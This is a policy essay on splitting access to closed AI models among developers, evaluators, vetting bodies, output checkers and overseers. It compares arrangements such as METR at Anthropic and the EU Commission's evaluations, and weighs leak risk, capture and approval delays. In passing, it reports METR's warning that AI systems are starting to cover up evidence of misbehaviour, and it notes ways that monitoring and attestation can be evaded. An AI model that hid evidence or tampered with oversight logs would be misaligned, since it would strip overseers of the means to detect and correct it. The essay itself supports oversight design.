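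In an evaluation by the European Commission, the developer would keep the weights and probably host the model. The Commission would choose the experts, specify their tools and access, control what they disclose under EU confidentiality rules, and oversee the work through its AI Office. Under the White House accord, each company keeps the weights, hosts the model, controls the tools, chooses its own auditor and can negotiate what the auditor reveals, while a committee of the company's own board oversees the work.

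## How the arrangements compare: trust, delay, leaks and concentrated power

The eight cases divide the six access tasks very differently. The European Commission's evaluations and the White House accord come from the same case but have separate rows because they have little in common.

| Arrangement | Custody | Hosting | Tools | Vetting | Output checking | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
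| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Anthropic | No outside body |
| AISI's tests | Developer, probably | AISI, for the test environment | AISI | AISI | AISI | No standing outside body |
| NDIF | Weights are public | NCSA | Northeastern | Login; some model makers | None described | NSF, as funder |
| Google's enclave pilot | Google | Google | Google and OpenMined | Google | Both sides approve code beforehand | No outside body |
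| MacAskill's plan | Nine states | Data centres across those states | Contracted companies | Not covered | Not covered | Board of governments |
| EU platform data | Platform | Coordinator sets terms | Coordinator sets terms | Coordinator | Coordinator sets terms | Coordinator and Commission |
| UK government data | Public bodies | Accredited processors | Processors | Statistics Authority and processors | Processors | Statistics Authority |
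| Commission evaluation | Developer | Developer, probably | Commission specifies | Commission | Commission | AI Office |
| White House accord | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company can negotiate | Committee of the company's board |

A list of tasks doesn't show who could spoil a study or lose the model.

| Arrangement | Can stop the work | Can block publication | Can leak the weights or data |
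|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, within narrow categories | Anthropic |
| AISI's tests | Developer or AISI | Depends on their agreement | Developer |
| NDIF | NDIF and NCSA | Nobody | Already public |
| Google's enclave pilot | Google | Depends on the agreement | Google |
| MacAskill's plan | Any four founding states | Not covered | Any six founders, or whoever runs the unlocked model |
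| EU platform data | Coordinator | Coordinator, through its terms | Platform; researchers who receive files |
| UK government data | Public body, processor or Statistics Authority | Processor | Public bodies and processors |
| Commission evaluation | Commission; developer, at the risk of a fine | Commission | Developer; experts, if they receive a copy |
| White House accord | Company | Company | Company |

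As far as the public knows, every developer that has let outsiders study a closed model could still leak the weights on its own or end the study. Outside bodies have taken over vetting and oversight mainly where the protected material is data rather than a model, so the case for dividing the tasks further relies partly on analogy to data access.

### What division protects against

A developer that runs the whole process can shape a study without falsifying anything. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists four kinds of decision where the developer has to give up some control: who the evaluators are and who pays them, what they study and how, what they can access, and what happens to their results. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues pointed out that whoever grants access has a de facto veto over everything else.

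OpenAI gave up only some of this control when, on November 16, 2026, it announced embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for its six weeks on site. Transluce takes no payment, can use some of its own tools and has editorial control over its report. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on each request for more access, and can ask for redactions. It also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a serious restriction because hardly anyone else can test them. If a separate body vetted the staff and an overseer ruled on access, OpenAI could still object, but it would have to persuade that body or the overseer.

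A second body can also catch honest mistakes. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of the errors in a file of activations. If a second reviewer has the same miss rate and the two fail independently, together they miss only 1%. But if half of the missed errors can't be seen in the file at all, they still miss 5.5%. Facebook's missing users were an error of this kind. A reviewer who can go back to the source is therefore much more useful than another reader of the same file.

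Dividing these roles also makes capture harder. A developer that wins over the vetting body must still win over the output checker and the overseer, unless it pays all three. Anderljung and colleagues cite Enron, whose outside auditors failed to report fraud partly because they were not independent of its management. They suggest having several teams examine the same model and rewarding those that find flaws.

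### What division costs

Each additional body needs accounts and keys that could be stolen, and Hurel and colleagues rate stolen credentials as a medium risk. The harm from a theft depends on what the credential gives access to. METR (2026) called a March 2026 theft a near miss because the key that attackers stole gave access only to public models. For the same reason, an output checker should have keys to finished files but not to the model.

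Dividing the work among several bodies also makes it harder to establish who is responsible for an accident. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face hack among 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California had one obvious defendant, but if one body had built the agents' tools, another had hosted them and a third had approved the project, each could have blamed the others.

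The most predictable drawback of requiring several approvals is that sound projects get rejected. Suppose a project needs approval from five bodies, and each wrongly rejects 10% of sound projects, independently of the others. Only about 59% of sound projects (0.9⁵) would pass all five. Together the bodies would stop about four sound projects in ten, even though none of them would look unreasonable on its own.

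Some of these approvals repeat the same checks. If three of the five bodies each check the researcher's identity, training and conflicts of interest, they could agree to rely on one check. Three separate approvals would remain, and 73% of sound projects would pass. The risk is that unsound projects also become more likely to pass. The table is based on each body approving 20% of unsound projects.

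| Separate approvals | Sound projects that pass | Unsound projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 59% | 0.03% |
| Three | 73% | 0.8% |
| Two | 81% | 4% |
| One | 90% | 20% |

Requiring three approvals instead of five admits 14 more of every 100 sound projects and less than one more of every 100 unsound ones. Requiring one instead of two admits only 9 more of every 100 sound projects and 16 more of every 100 unsound ones. Two or three approvals look about right for research in which nobody receives the weights, since a bad project could do much less harm than the LLaMA leak. In practice, bodies that read the same documents will often make the same mistakes, so long chains of approval would reject fewer sound projects than the table suggests, but their extra checks would also catch fewer unsound ones.

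A good appeals process could help sound projects as much as merging approvals. If appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections, each body in effect approves 95% of sound projects, and 77% pass all five. With three bodies and appeals, 86% pass. Appeals take time, but the bodies can save some by reviewing in parallel. Five reviews of six weeks each take 30 weeks in sequence and six if they all start together.

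### Too few hands

Merging approvals gives fewer bodies more power. In September 2026, Satya Nadella warned that "this cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and asked for broad representation of countries and fields, including academia. The Tribune took "this" to mean the governance of AI (*Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems*, 2026), while Hindustan Times took it to mean the development of powerful AI (*‘Can’t be controlled by a handful’*). The warning makes sense on either reading, because a developer, an evaluator or a state could end up with most of the access.

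A developer would gain power if it bought an outside company that examines its models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Few outside companies can study the internals of the largest models, so one such purchase could remove much of the independent capacity to do this work.

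METR is the evaluator most likely to become dominant. It works inside Anthropic, has agreed to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and reviewed AISI's July test. Suppose any evaluator has a 10% chance of having a blind spot for a particular danger. If one evaluator examines five developers, there is a 10% chance that it misses the danger at all of them. If five evaluators examine one developer each, the chance that all five miss it falls to 0.001%, although the chance that at least one does rises to 41%. Having more evaluators keeps one mistake from affecting the whole industry, though it doesn't reduce the average number of misses. A discovery at one developer can also prompt the others to look again. Anthropic says it is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

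Another worry is that the teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic admitted METR. He argued that a team with employee-level access would receive as many documents as an employee does and spend most of its capacity keeping up. He noted that large banks get whole teams of rotating resident examiners. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes a six-person team, which will spend four months at OpenAI.

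Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but they could find common problems by reading a random sample. If 5% of a company's incident reports understate what happened, 60 reports picked at random have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those, even if the company has 100,000 reports. They would almost certainly miss a fault that appears in only one report in 10,000. The evaluators would also need to draw the sample themselves from a complete list, and METR and Redwood found gaps in the records they first received at OpenAI.

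In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. More staff would not answer this objection, but Anthropic could meet it by letting an outside overseer decide when METR's access ends. Gyges also thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules that accountants follow, because of its staff's personal ties.

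States can concentrate control over access without intending to. Ireland decides most applications for platform data because so many platforms have their EU base there. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models in June 2026, and a British institute or a Dutch university could have done nothing about it.

Strict rules can have a similar effect even if every institution behaves well. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that overly restrictive access can centralise power over AI and stifle research. For example, people who speak a language with little written material may depend on outsiders being able to fine-tune a model for it. Restrictions could also waste a period in which models are still fairly safe to study. But the paper gives equal weight to the dangers of overly permissive access, because nobody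 can retract a model once it has spread, and a bad decision in one country creates risks in every country.

These two concerns conflict only partly, because a developer can be very strict about who holds the weights and still be fairly generous about who may run a probe. Copying weights is irreversible, but a company can quickly close an account used to run experiments. Kembery and colleagues recommend developing reversible kinds of access, such as fine-tuning through a company's own interface.

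### Access equal to insiders'

*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, goes further, arguing that outside safety researchers should be able to use the same models as a developer's own staff. It predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. The essay uses a forecasting model to estimate that in June 2028 the best internal AI would speed up software research 2.8 times, compared with roughly 2 times for AI three months older. By February 2029 the figures would be 84 and 9. The essay acknowledges that these figures probably overstate the gap for outsiders, and such forecasts are very uncertain, but it is right that the delay matters more as progress speeds up.

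The essay is mostly about using models to do research faster. One commenter said that studying the models is about equally important and needs different access, including fine-tuning, internals and the ability to write the start of a model's answer. The commenter also thought that the added risk would be small if there were, say, a fifth as many outsiders with access as insiders. If each of 1,000 employees has a 0.01% chance of causing a leak, the overall risk is 9.5%, and adding 200 equally careful outsiders would raise it to 11.3%. This reasoning holds only if the outsiders work on the same controlled systems as the employees and take no copies home.

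"Equal" also needs a definition, since employees don't all have the same access. The same commenter expected companies to restrict their best models to an increasingly narrow group of staff. The EU's rules deal with this by letting the European Commission ask for any level of access that a provider gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the draft version of this wording, partly because the wording makes long legal battles over access less likely.

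OpenAI made a vaguer promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". In November, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

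### What lets one institution rely on another

Dividing the tasks saves no effort if each body repeats the others' work because it doesn't trust them. Shared audit logs are an easy way to start building that trust. Each body records what it received, approved and passed on, and includes in each entry a hash of the previous one. Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so a body that kept a recent hash will notice. The model must also have no access to the logs. METR advised developers in October 2026 to treat monitoring tools as critical to security, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

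Attestation gives the vetting body evidence of what a host actually ran, beyond what the host reported in its log. The vetting body can compare the hash of the program it approved with the hash in the enclave's signed report, though a hostile host may still be able to forge that report.

Liability gives each body a reason to do careful work that others can use. An access agreement could make the host liable to anyone the research harms and let it recover what it pays from whichever body was at fault. The injured party would then have one defendant, as California did, and the host would have a strong interest in the vetting body doing its job well.

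Mutual recognition is still at an early stage. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the EU, set out shared practices for third-party evaluators, but these do not require one member to accept an evaluator that another has approved. Recognition can be incomplete even within one institution. When the European Commission invited experts to discuss qualifications for the evaluators that companies use, it left out the requirements for experts it appoints itself, so an evaluator might have to qualify twice to examine the same model.

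Recognition is safer if a body can withdraw it quickly, but the right to withdraw also gives each body another veto. One solution is to let any body suspend a project for a few days but let only the overseer end it, with published reasons. AISI's security team stopped the July runs in about an hour, faster than any committee would have.

Public reports of refusals discourage a company from using its veto. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body beyond the company's management will see what the public can't. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can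 say so, according to Mowshowitz.

Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* disagreed about how open evaluators should be about their access. One suggested that evaluators who reveal special access become targets for hackers and prompt other groups to demand the same access. Another objected that safety organisations should not make the companies' arguments for them. Security is a poor reason to hide a company's refusal to grant access, because a refusal leaves the evaluator with nothing for hackers to steal. Disclosing each refusal immediately could let people work out which other requests had succeeded, but reporting refusals together once a year would reduce this risk.

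### One way to divide the work

These parts could be combined for the experiment on test awareness, in which a university researcher wants to test 10,000 prompts on a closed model. The developer would keep the weights and run them in its own enclave, because it would still have its own copy if another body held one, and either copy could be stolen. Other bodies would take over most of the decisions.

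The researcher would get accredited once, write the program with standard tools and test it on an open-weight model. A vetting body would review the project and pass the program to the developer under a code number. The developer would have 15 days to object on grounds of security or trade secrets, and the overseer would rule on any objection. After the run, an output checker would examine the 10,000 probe scores together with everything other projects had already exported. A second laboratory would watch the developer rerun a random 100 of the prompts.

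In the table, "demonstrated" means that someone has done it with an AI model, though often only a public one.

| Part of the arrangement | Who does it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights while outsiders test the model | Developer | Demonstrated |
| Supplying tools for remote experiments on internals | Academic tool builder | Demonstrated, on open-weight models |
| Accrediting researchers once for several hosts | National accreditor | Demonstrated only for data |
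| Hiding the researcher's name from the developer | Vetting body | Untried |
| Ruling on the developer's objections within a deadline | Overseer | Untried, though EU law provides for it with platform data |
| Recording activations in an enclave | Developer | Demonstrated, on an open-weight model |
| Having outsiders verify the attestation | Independent verifier | Demonstrated, on a small public model |
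| Proving that the tested weights are those customers use | Independent verifier | Untried |
| Checking each result before release | Output checker | Demonstrated only for data |
| Tracking whether all releases together reveal the weights | Output checker | Untried |
| Rerunning a random sample of prompts | Second laboratory | Untried |
| Publishing reasons for rejections and withdrawing accreditation | Overseer | Demonstrated only for data |

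The developer could still leak the weights without anyone's help, as it can today. A dishonest researcher would have to get an extraction program past the vetting body and the program's results past the output checker. If each has an independent 5% chance of missing the attempt, both miss it 0.25% of the time. A sound project would need two outside approvals and would have to overcome any objection from the developer. If each of these three steps wrongly stops 10% of the sound projects that reach it, about 73% get through.

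This arrangement suits researchers who already know what they want to measure. Those who need to explore raw activations would have to work on the developer's premises and take out only checked results. OpenAI has done something similar by letting Goodfire's interpretability researchers analyse model internals on site. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. OpenAI could give the same access to researchers chosen by an independent body.

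A developer could try the untested parts on an old closed model, whose weights would do much less damage if they leaked than a frontier model's would. Before any researcher applies, it could pay a red team to try to extract the weights through the output checker. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a third party could manage a research interface of this kind, and named the US National AI Research Resource, a public programme, as a candidate.
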